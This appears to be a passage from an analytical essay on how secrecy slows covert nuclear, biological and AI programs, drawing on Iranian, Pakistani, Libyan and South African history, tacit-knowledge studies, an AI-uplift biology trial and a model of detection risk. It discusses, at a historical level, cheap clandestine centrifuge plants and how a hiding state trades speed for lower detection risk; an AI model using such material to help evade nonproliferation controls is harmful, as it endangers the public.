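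In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because exposure of its hidden nuclear work had brought international scrutiny and pressure. Some research continued in a less organized form, but the IAEA found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. Iran stopped long before it had a bomb, so this history can't show how long secrecy would have delayed one.

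The enrichment program continued in the open and grew much faster than it had in secret. In the fifteen years between the purchase of the designs and the exposure of Natanz, Iran had built no working enrichment plant. By the nuclear deal of 2015, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges at declared sites. Openness doesn't account for all of this growth, since the engineers also had many more years of experience by then. But the program grew faster even though they now faced sanctions, sabotage and the assassination of several colleagues.

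Iran also secretly built a second plant under a mountain at Fordow. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it in a brief letter. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with roughly 50,000 planned for Natanz. Secrecy limited the plant to less than a tenth of Natanz's planned capacity, and the definition of secrecy cost does not include this limit on size.

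Protection from attack was another motive for going underground. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, November 2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the country built its underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks. He also said that the IAEA had supervised all of Iran's facilities, but the agency did not supervise Natanz before 2003 or Fordow before 2009.

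By late 2024, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, but would probably have needed several months to more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had only just declared the Isfahan plant. A second war began in February 2026, and the fighting wound down in April.

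Outsiders knew less about Iran's nuclear program at the end of 2026 than two years earlier. The IAEA inspected almost every day before June 2025, but has had no access to the bombed sites since. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material were unaccounted for. The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all this material in peaceful use, but this is not a finding that Iran had diverted any of it.

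The inspectors did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. They had planned to visit it on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started. In June 2026, IAEA director Rafael Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan.

In her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking a country that had already mastered the production of nuclear material might speed up its pursuit of a bomb and give outsiders a false sense of security. Iran is close to that case. Many of its experienced engineers survived, but they lost most of their known equipment, and foreign intelligence services were watching them closely. By the end of 2026, nobody outside Iran had enough information to tell whether her warning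 was coming true.

### Similar machines, very different speeds

The centrifuges in all four countries descended from European designs. Khan had stolen Pakistan's, his network sold them to Libya and Iran, and German engineers who knew the technology helped Iraq. This makes it possible to compare how long each country took to get a machine working:

| Country | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
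| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory, 1976 | First enriched uranium, 1978 | 2 |
| Iraq | Start of the centrifuge project, 1987 | One working machine, 1990 | 3 |
| Libya | Agreement with Khan's network, 1991 | First successful test, without uranium, 2000 | 9 |
| Iran | Purchase of designs and parts, 1987 | First test with uranium, 1999 | 12 |

These milestones are not identical, and a single machine is much easier to build than a factory. But all four programs were secret, and the slowest took about six times as long as the fastest, so secrecy can't explain most of the difference. Pakistan had an engineer who had worked in the industry and a government that badly wanted the result. Iraq assigned a large staff to the problem after 1987, while Libya had very few people who could do the work. Iran was fighting a long war when it bought its designs, and it seems to have given the project low priority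 for some years.

The histories are more consistent about how hiding changed technical choices. Iraq adopted a method that the United States had abandoned forty years earlier, Libya moved unfinished equipment, and Iran planned a hidden plant a small fraction of the size of its main one. Pakistan was lucky that the centrifuge designs Khan stole also suited a small, inconspicuous plant.

The four programs had different outcomes after they were exposed. Libya gave up its entire program. Iran stopped its organized weapons work but expanded enrichment. Iraq lost its program because it had lost a war, and inspectors could then dismantle what they found. Pakistan was exposed earliest, within about three years of opening Khan's laboratory, and was the only one of the four to build a bomb. Other governments knew about Pakistan's program and had reasons not to stop it, as with Germany's violations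 of the Versailles Treaty.

Faster programs can stay hidden too. Iraq hid thousands of scientists and several billion dollars of work for ten years while inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site. Libya and Pakistan alone would suggest that only slow programs stay hidden, since Libya hid its work for twenty years but produced nothing, and Pakistan moved quickly and was soon found out.

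## Interviews, histories and trials on tacit knowledge

Libya had trouble using the equipment and documents it had bought, which is consistent with research by sociologists of science on how much tacit knowledge drawings and reports leave out. A secret program that gets the documents but can't meet the people who wrote them may have to work out the missing knowledge by trial and error.

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the concept of tacit knowledge in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared government control of science, and that the idea appealed to him because a state could never take possession of personal knowledge. Like Kantrowitz, Polanyi therefore had a political reason to favor his own theory. Later researchers found stronger evidence for it by watching scientists try to copy one another's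 work.

### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories in the United States and Britain tried to copy a new kind of gas laser first built at a laboratory in Quebec. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found that nobody built a working copy from written sources alone. Every successful builder had talked to someone who had already made one work. Advice from a middleman who had never built the laser was not enough, and some scientists failed even after talking freely with a successful builder.

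Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up near the electrode on a metal frame.

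Some tacit knowledge has never been written down but could be, and a spy or a new recruit could pass it on in a minute. The problem with the wire, for example, takes one sentence to explain once somebody has noticed it. Other skills, such as riding a bicycle, take practice however good the instructions are. Secrecy probably does more lasting harm when the missing skill is one that takes practice.

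Collins's other well-known case lasted much longer. A group at Moscow State University had measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating, which indicates its quality. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Western scientists could not repeat the result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the difficulty was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy. But Collins attributes only part of the failure to missing tacit knowledge. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014), which calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot", describes how the dispute bred mistrust between the laboratories. Scientists who doubt a result have less reason to keep trying to reproduce it, so not all of the twenty years was spent learning a skill.

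### Interviews with bomb designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the world would partly lose the ability to make them. MacKenzie gives their evidence at length in *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Neither interviewer had a security clearance, and the interviews covered only unclassified matters.

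The designers said that even the best computer simulations only approximate a real explosion, so they also relied on judgment, which they had learned from senior colleagues and from nuclear tests. Dennis reports that an American weapons laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

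Many designers opposed a test ban, so these witnesses had an interest in saying that judgment depends on testing, which would make a ban dangerous. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem and reply that the few designers who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists also did not claim that their programs were sufficient, though they might have gained by doing so.

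Their historical evidence begins at Los Alamos. The first plans for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, because the physicists thought designing a bomb would be fairly easy once they had the material. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many were solving engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

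MacKenzie and Spinardi also compare how long later programs took:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed American design, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with the design |
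| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and fragments of design data |

None of the later countries was faster than the first, even though they knew a bomb was possible and two of them set out to copy one. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that each had to reinvent much of the work, but they decline to say how long the design alone takes, because the dates also include the years spent making plutonium or enriched uranium.

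The table also contains a comparison that fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument poorly. Britain had people who had worked on the original bomb, while the Soviet Union had only papers, yet Britain took a year longer. Britain had less money for the project, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Money and priority apparently mattered more than personal contact in this case. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that nearly every country's first test seems to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is hard to acquire without a teacher. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had, so tacit knowledge may matter less once a country has its first weapon.

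The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which partly tested the prediction that the skill would die out. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train a new generation, though senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability depends on expert judgment. The skill has survived so far, and the government has spent a great deal of money to preserve it.

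An open program without experienced designers would also need the ten years it takes to train one, so those years count toward $T$, the time the project would take if its sponsor ran it openly. Secrecy lengthens the training only when it keeps learners away from people who could have taught them.

### How hiding gets in the way of learning

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that building a biological weapon depends on knowledge that a team shares and no member has in full. People pass it on by working near each other, moving between groups and trusting each other enough to ask for help. Managers of a covert program have reasons to prevent all three.

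Covert programs divide their staff into separate teams, and work stalls when one team hands it to the next, as it did between Soviet facilities. Even competent teams lose time this way, because the receiving team has to rely on a written protocol for everything the first team knew.

The need to trust everyone also affects hiring. Leaders who fear exposure may prefer a loyal scientist to a better one, and he will then train his successors. The staff can't consult outside specialists to make up for his weaknesses.

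When staff report false results, these problems are harder to notice and the team can't learn from its experiments. This sometimes happened in the Iraqi program and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological weapons. Managers in both punished failure severely. Some Soviet scientists also reported false results. Skills also fade without use, so a program that has to stop work and move its equipment may lose some of what its staff had learned.

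Secrecy causes only some of these problems. Dictators and cult leaders punish bad news in their open projects too, and a government that tolerated honest reports could run a covert project without doing so. Hiring for loyalty is harder to avoid, but it does little harm if the sponsor already has many vetted experts to choose from. The division into teams and the lack of outside contacts follow most directly from secrecy.

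*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview, gives some idea of how long weapons skills take to learn. Leading virologists at a new Soviet laboratory needed about five years, even with trainers from an older facility. American veterans who started from nothing told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley they needed about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough. The difference suggests that experienced teachers save a lot of time, but the veterans were judging their own confidence, which is hard to compare with the Soviet laboratory's first five years.

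Such testimony can also depend heavily on the question. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept mentioning further skills they would need, and eventually decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. The second answers are probably better because they drew on what the interviewees had actually done, but a list of obstacles can make any project sound harder than it is.

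### Two small programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that small teams also face these problems, even if their members can simply talk to each other. She found the same organizational obstacles in South Africa's biological weapons program and in Aum Shinrikyo.

South Africa's program, Project Coast, began in the early 1980s under Wouter Basson, a military doctor. It worked through front companies, and Basson was the main link between their scientists and the generals who paid for the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that it spent twelve years and more than \$30 million and produced only poisons for assassinations. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later criticized the military command for approving expensive work that it did not understand. The generals could hardly correct a scientific mistake if everything they knew came from Basson. But if they mainly wanted poisons for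 killing individual opponents, the program was less of a failure than its lack of a larger weapon suggests.

Aum Shinrikyo spent about six years and \$10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. The group valued devotion to its leader, Shoko Asahara, over competence. Asahara wanted quick results, and his scientists skipped necessary steps. When they got poor results with one agent, they switched to another and had to start learning again, because skill with one organism transfers poorly to the next.

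Both organizations did much better with other weapons that they also developed in secret. Aum made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. South Africa began its nuclear weapons work in 1971 and had a weapon by 1979, according to MacKenzie. MacKenzie and Spinardi add in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the South African effort was fairly small and that American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

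Secrecy alone therefore can't explain the two biological failures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could reply that living organisms are less predictable than metals and chemicals, so biology depends more on tacit knowledge and is set back more when people can't share it. That is plausible, and it would mean that a delay measured in biology overstates the delay in any field where more of the knowledge is written down.

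### A bomb designed from public sources

In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how much a small group could achieve with written knowledge. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the secret Nth Country Experiment was meant to find out whether capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information. The laboratory chose three young physicists with recent doctorates because they were unfamiliar with the subject.

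In less than three years the physicists had a detailed design, and Livermore's experts judged that it would probably have worked. This is good evidence that someone can design a first bomb without personal contact with an earlier designer. The physicists resembled the most favorable kind of covert team, since they were few, able and free to talk to each other.

The physicists didn't have to make plutonium, machine metal, buy equipment or hide from anyone, and nobody built the bomb. When they wanted a test, they described it and the laboratory's experts calculated the result. A real team would have had to learn how to do those tests, and would sometimes have got wrong answers without realizing it. The experiment therefore left out most of the work in which MacKenzie and Spinardi think tacit knowledge matters. It also had no second group with an experienced adviser, so it can't show how much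 time an adviser would have saved.

### Novices, the internet and AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of hands-on work with far more people. It recruited 153 volunteers with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Neither group could email experts or post questions on forums.

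The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

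The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

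Growing human cells, one of the central tasks, was easier than experts had expected. Of the volunteers without AI, 55 percent succeeded, compared with 69 percent of those with it. Experts had thought the task would be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives this judgment as an example of something scientists struggle to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video may convey some skills that text leaves out, so people may be able to learn some tacit skills without a teacher in the room.

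The trial lacks the most useful comparison for studying secrecy, a third group with an experienced technician to ask. Every volunteer was cut off from experts, so the results don't show how much the isolation hindered them. The volunteers also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had no need to hide. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst risk. The AI models are now more than a year old, and the same trial might find a larger effect with newer models and users who know them better.

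### How much of AI research is in the code

A computer can carry out an AI training program as written, whereas people building a laser from a diagram need knowledge that the diagram leaves out. A team that copied a company's code, settings and training data, and had similar chips, could repeat much of its work. A finished model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run. Stolen AI files could therefore be more useful to a covert project than the American bomb design was to Soviet engineers, who still had to build an industry to use it.

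Other parts of the work are harder to copy. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run with scarce computing time, judge whether data are good enough, and notice early when an expensive training run is going wrong. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of one large training run, which records repeated restarts after hardware failed or the training became unstable. Each time, the staff had to decide what to change. Code written for one company's data center may also fail on a mixed collection of smuggled chips, and people who don't know the reasons for certain settings will find it harder to adapt.

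How much these skills matter is largely a guess, because sociologists have not studied AI laboratories as closely as Collins studied the laser builders. Fast feedback is one reason to think a hidden team could learn many of them alone. A small AI experiment can finish in hours, and the computer measures the result, so the team can practice often. It would get much less practice with very large training runs, because each one would occupy most of its chips.

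Tacit skills also tend to get built into standard tools. Dennis describes how a common method of copying DNA once worked only for a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until companies built the skill into a machine. Free software already replaces such skill in many routine parts of AI training, and AI models that write code may replace it in others. These models can run a program and test whether it works, whereas Hong's volunteers had to carry out the AI's advice by hand. The trial's main result is therefore weak evidence of how far AI could replace missing experts in AI research.

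Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops an illicit weapons program, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. A covert AI project could avoid some of this by hiring a few people who had recently trained large models, much as Pakistan gained from Khan's years in the European centrifuge industry, though how many such people exist is a separate question. Plan A would require declared projects to publish their methods, which would give a cheat the written part of the knowledge. If AI is at all like laser building, the cheat would still want someone with hands-on experience.

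## Separating secrecy from sanctions, isolation and lack of resources

States that hide weapons programs are often also poor, sanctioned, isolated or badly governed, so the history of one program can rarely show which of these problems slowed it most. Political scientists have tried to separate the causes by comparing all the countries known to have sought nuclear weapons, but only about twenty countries have done so, and researchers disagree about how to count several of them.

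### Hidden programs and protected ones

*Seeking the Bomb* (Narang 2022) identifies four strategies for pursuing nuclear weapons. Hedgers, such as Japan, develop the ability to build a bomb later but don't build one. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and France, go as fast as they can because nobody is likely to stop them. Sheltered pursuers, such as Israel and North Korea, work under the protection of a major power that tolerates the program. Hiders, such as Iraq and Syria, have no protector, so they put secrecy ahead of speed and hope to surprise the world with a finished weapon.

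Narang counts 19 states that actively sought nuclear weapons, 10 of which got them, although his table lists only 18 different states. No state failed if it raced openly for a bomb or pursued one under a major power's protection. Of the 10 attempts to build a bomb in secret, only South Africa's succeeded.

Narang argues that states hide their programs because they expect stronger countries to attack or punish them, and he does not conclude from the hiders' one success in ten that secrecy cripples a program. According to a review from NDU Press (2024), his theory is a decision tree based on a state's security threats, defense treaties, domestic politics, vulnerability to intervention and superpower protection. Narang says it correctly predicts 40 of 46 choices of strategy. If he is right, hiders were in more danger than other states before they hid anything, so their failures can't be blamed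 on secrecy alone.

Sheltered pursuers also kept a great deal secret. Israel misled American visitors about its reactor at Dimona, and North Korea is one of the most secretive states. The gap between their record and that of the hiders is therefore probably due more to protection than to openness.

### Management and money

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. He finds the decline puzzling because the science had become much better known.

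The 17-year average comes from three projects of very different lengths: South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. It also depends on which date counts as the end of each project. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and uses the 2009 test. Counting North Korea as finished in 2006 and Pakistan in 1985 lowers the average to about 15 years. That is still twice the earlier figure, but an average of three projects can't be very precise.

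Hymans blames bad management. He thinks most of the early projects were in states where institutions kept political leaders from interfering in technical decisions and scientists could run their own work, while most of the later ones were in states where a powerful leader could overrule experts, reward flattery and set groups against each other.

Hymans's main test is China, which was poor, isolated and in turmoil but exploded a bomb after nine years. He credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who valued expertise over political loyalty. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans adds that the bomb came three years ahead of schedule, just before the Cultural Revolution could have wrecked the project.

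He also argues that inspections can't explain the slowdown, because it began in the 1970s and inspections were weak until the early 1990s. He argues that poverty can't explain it either, because the countries that failed started with a higher average income per person than the countries that succeeded. This second argument is weaker, because oil made Libya rich without giving it many engineers, and average income doesn't measure how much a government spent on its bomb.

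Narang objects that Hymans assumes every state was trying to finish as quickly as possible. A state hiding its program may accept years of delay to avoid attention, in which case its slowness is a choice rather than a sign of incompetence. Hymans's argument also risks being circular, since historians can easily find bad management in a project they know failed.

The effects of management are hard to separate from those of secrecy. Around 1950, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, a secret laboratory on a remote island to develop controlled fusion. Richter had no peer-reviewed publications. He reported success, and Perón announced it to the world. It soon became clear that Richter had misread his experiment. Hymans uses the story to show how easily a badly run government can hire the wrong foreigner. But secrecy also kept Argentina's own physicists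 from checking Richter's work before the announcement.

### Cheap centrifuges

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that enriching uranium is no longer expensive, which would mean that small budgets don't explain why hidden programs are slow. He thinks nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. A passage from his article, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes a plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build. It would produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as \$20 million.

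Kemp's evidence is mainly historical. According to MIT News, he studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed their technical directors. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with few people and simple technology, while LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the count at 13 of 20. Kemp also cites secret American and British studies. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the contractor Union Carbide judged in one such American report, around 1960, that a small clandestine plant would not be too difficult to build.

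Kemp and Hymans seem to disagree because they count different things. Kemp counts countries that got centrifuges to work, including some with open civilian programs, while Hymans counts those that built bombs, so a country can succeed by Kemp's measure and still lack a weapon. Together, their findings suggest that money was rarely the main obstacle. Iraq and Libya each spent far more than \$20 million on enrichment, and neither built a bomb.

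Kemp's small plant would also be very hard to detect, so a competent state that chose it might not have to give up much size or speed to stay hidden.

### Sanctions that work before a program starts

Sanctions can slow a program by cutting off equipment, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that their main effect is to deter countries from starting one. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller attributes the decline to an American policy, begun in 1976, that made military and economic support conditional on forgoing nuclear weapons. Countries that depended heavily on the United States were the most likely to abstain, and South Korea and Taiwan held back even after they had started programs.

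If the threat of sanctions deters countries with close ties to the United States, the countries that still pursue covert programs, and so are left to study, will mostly be isolated ones with little to lose. Their programs might be slow because of that isolation, even if secrecy caused no delay.

Miller's argument can't explain all of the slowdown Hymans found, because five of the ten later projects began before 1976 and only two of those succeeded. Other scholars also doubt that American threats had as much effect as Miller claims. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States against the spread of nuclear weapons. Two other reviewers think he pays too little attention to limits on the supply of nuclear technology. Such limits would slow an open program as well as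 a hidden one.

### South Africa

South Africa is the best available test of whether a program can succeed despite both secrecy and sanctions. Narang and Hymans both date the start of its weapons project to 1974 and its first bomb to 1979. Hymans calls the project the only truly efficient one begun after 1970.

South Africa hid only part of its nuclear program. In 1970 it announced that it had developed its own method of enriching uranium, but claimed the purpose was peaceful. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to enter the enrichment plant. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang attributes South Africa's success partly to weak foreign intelligence and partly to the country's skill at hiding how much uranium the plant could enrich.

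South Africa's nuclear weapons program was not well hidden. In 1977, the Soviet Union noticed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. Under foreign pressure, South Africa abandoned the test site but kept building the bomb. The African National Congress, the banned opposition movement, also knew about the program and campaigned against it abroad (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2024). As with Pakistan, other countries suspected the program before it had produced a weapon but did not stop it.

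South Africa also faced growing penalties. The United States withheld reactor fuel, and the United Nations imposed an arms embargo in November 1977. Both measures came after South Africa had built much of its enrichment plant. The country had its own uranium, a developed industry and well-trained scientists. It also chose the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another and doesn't need a test.

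South Africa's short schedule puts a rough limit on the delay from secrecy. If secrecy had doubled the project's length ($s = 1$), an open project would have taken two and a half years, which is hard to believe because the Manhattan Project took longer. A delay of 25 percent would imply an open project of four years, which is possible. But the limit depends on the starting date. MacKenzie puts the start of South African weapons work in 1971, which makes it an eight-year project. An open project would then have taken four years even if secrecy had doubled the time, and the Soviet project was that fast. The South African case therefore shows that a hidden and sanctioned program can finish in reasonable time, but it doesn't rule out a substantial delay from secrecy.

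Historians know this much only because South Africa gave up its weapons and disclosed them in 1993. In a technical history of the program, Kelley (2020) notes that such stories rarely have an end.

### Comparing programs by five causes

The table below compares eight weapons programs and two stages of Iran's enrichment work. "Secrecy" means how hard a government tried to hide the effort from other governments. All the ratings are rough, and those for management rely heavily on Hymans.

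| Program | Secrecy | Sanctions | Isolation | Resources | Management | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1954–60 | Moderate | None | Low | Good | Good | Bomb in 6 years |
| China, 1955–64 | Moderate | Trade embargo | High after 1960 | Poor country, top priority | Good | Bomb in 9 years |
| South Africa, 1974–79 | High | Some, mostly late | Growing | Good | Good | Bomb in 5 years |
| Pakistan, 1972 to mid-1980s | High until 1979 | On and off | Moderate | Limited | Mixed | Bomb in 12 to 15 years |
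| North Korea, 1980–2006 | High | Heavy | High | Limited | Probably poor | First test after 26 years |
| Iraq, 1981–91 | High | Few before 1990 | Moderate | Plenty of money | Poor | No bomb |
| Libya, 1981–2003 | High | Heavy | High | Money, few experts | Poor | No bomb |
| Yugoslavia, 1974–87 | High | None | Low | Moderate | Poor | No bomb |
| Iran's enrichment, 1987–2002 | High | Some | Moderate | Limited at first | Not known | No working plant |
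| Iran's enrichment, 2003–15 | Mostly low | Heavy | Moderate | Better, with experienced staff | Not known | About 19,000 centrifuges |

No two of the eight weapons programs differ only in secrecy. France and South Africa may come closest. South Africa was more secretive and faced more sanctions, but finished about as quickly as France. This is some evidence against a large slowdown from secrecy, although France built a more difficult kind of bomb and South Africa had a head start on enrichment.

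Several pairs of programs were about equally secret but had very different results. South Africa's and Yugoslavia's both began in 1974. Yugoslavia faced no sanctions comparable to South Africa's, and many of its scientists had trained in leading Western laboratories. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), President Tito ordered his generals to produce a bomb after India's nuclear test that year, but they failed. Hymans writes that thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers, including key members of the original nuclear team, left for better careers in the West. Isolation doesn't always slow a program, because contact with foreign science can lead its staff to leave.

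The two stages of Iran's enrichment work, first secret and then open, come closest to isolating the effect of secrecy, because the country, the government and the basic technology stayed the same. The work went faster in the open, but the engineers also had more experience by then. The later plants were supposedly civilian, so the comparison can't show how much secrecy slows the design of a bomb. One imperfect comparison isn't enough to estimate $s$, and the studies of patents and scientific boycotts isolate the effect of lost communication much better.

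### Missing programs and interrupted ones

Researchers can count only the programs they know about. The dataset Hymans used, published in 2004, had no entry for Syria because outsiders did not yet know about its reactor. According to Narang, American and Israeli satellite images had shown the building for years without anyone recognizing what it was. In March 2007, Israel learned it was a reactor by copying files from a Syrian official's laptop, and with slightly better security Syria might still be missing from such datasets.

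Missing programs could bias the results either way. If five more states secretly tried to build a bomb and gave up, the success rate for hiding would be 1 in 15; if two more secretly succeeded, it would be 3 in 12. Hidden failures are probably more common than hidden successes, since a bomb can't deter anyone who doesn't know it exists. But a small project dropped after two years may have failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

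The lists also make interrupted programs look slow. These are the ten attempts at hiding, with Narang's dates:

| Country | Years | Length | How the attempt at hiding ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1970–74 | 4 | American pressure |
| South Africa | 1974–79 | 5 | Bomb |
| Algeria | 1986–92 | 6 | Exposure, then inspections |
| Pakistan | 1972–79 | 7 | Exposure, then American protection |
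| Syria | 2000–07 | 7 | Israeli air strike |
| Iraq | 1981–91 | 10 | Defeat in war |
| Yugoslavia | 1974–87 | 13 | Abandoned without a result |
| Taiwan | 1974–88 | 14 | American pressure |
| Iran | 1987–2003 | 16 | Exposure and pressure |
| Libya | 1981–2003 | 22 | Given up in negotiations |

South Korea, Algeria, Pakistan and Syria had seven years or less, and the early projects Hymans studied needed about seven on average. These dates therefore don't show whether the four were slow. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor when it was nearly complete, so Syria's dates show at most that a bomb would have taken more than seven years.

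The other five failures each lasted at least ten years without producing a bomb, so interruption can't be the whole explanation. Secrecy may have slowed them, but so may the bad management Hymans describes, and Taiwan also had to work around repeated American intervention. Some of the dates are doubtful too. Hymans starts Libya's project in 1970 rather than 1981. He doesn't count Taiwan as a dedicated weapons project, but he does include Brazil, which Narang leaves out because he thinks it was only hedging. Narang also considers the evidence about Algeria very murky.

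### Delay, deterrence and attack

A ban on weapons can prevent a bomb without slowing research, and such effects should not be counted in the delay caused by secrecy. The ban may deter a government from starting a program, as Miller argues, so that program never appears in a table of durations. It may also lead to discovery and an air strike, which can end even a fast and well-run program.

The chance of discovery does depend on the delay, however. Let $p$ be the chance that someone finds and stops the program in any one year. If $p$ stays constant, the chance that the program finishes is

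$$(1-p)^{T(1+s)},$$

where $T$ is the time in years that an open program would need. Take $T = 7$ and $p = 0.10$. Without any slowdown, the program has a 48 percent chance of finishing. If secrecy adds half again to the time ($s = 0.5$), the chance falls to 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the real chance of discovery changes as a project grows.

A government can also accept more delay to make discovery less likely. Suppose it buys parts in smaller lots and builds a smaller plant, which doubles the project's length to 14 years but cuts the yearly risk of discovery to 5 percent. The project then has a 49 percent chance of finishing, about the same as a seven-year project with a 10 percent yearly risk. Historians who knew only that the project took 14 years might attribute the delay to incompetent engineers.

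## The move of computing and AI research from defense to commercial firms

Most of the American evidence on secrecy comes from decades when the federal government paid for much of the country's research. At that time, a secret program could draw on many of the researchers in its field through government laboratories and contractors. Businesses now pay for most American research, and in AI they also own most of the equipment. A state project that cut itself off from them would probably lose more than the secret programs of the 1950s did.

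### Who pays for American research

In 1964, the federal government funded 66.8 percent of American research and development and businesses funded 30.8 percent, according to *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding*, a report from NCSES, the government's statistical agency for science. Business funding overtook federal funding in 1980. By 2023, businesses funded 75.5 percent and the federal government funded 18.3 percent.

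Federal research spending grew by about 3 percent a year after inflation between 1953 and 2023, while business spending grew by about 5 percent. Federal research funding fell from 1.86 percent of economic output in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled \$937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

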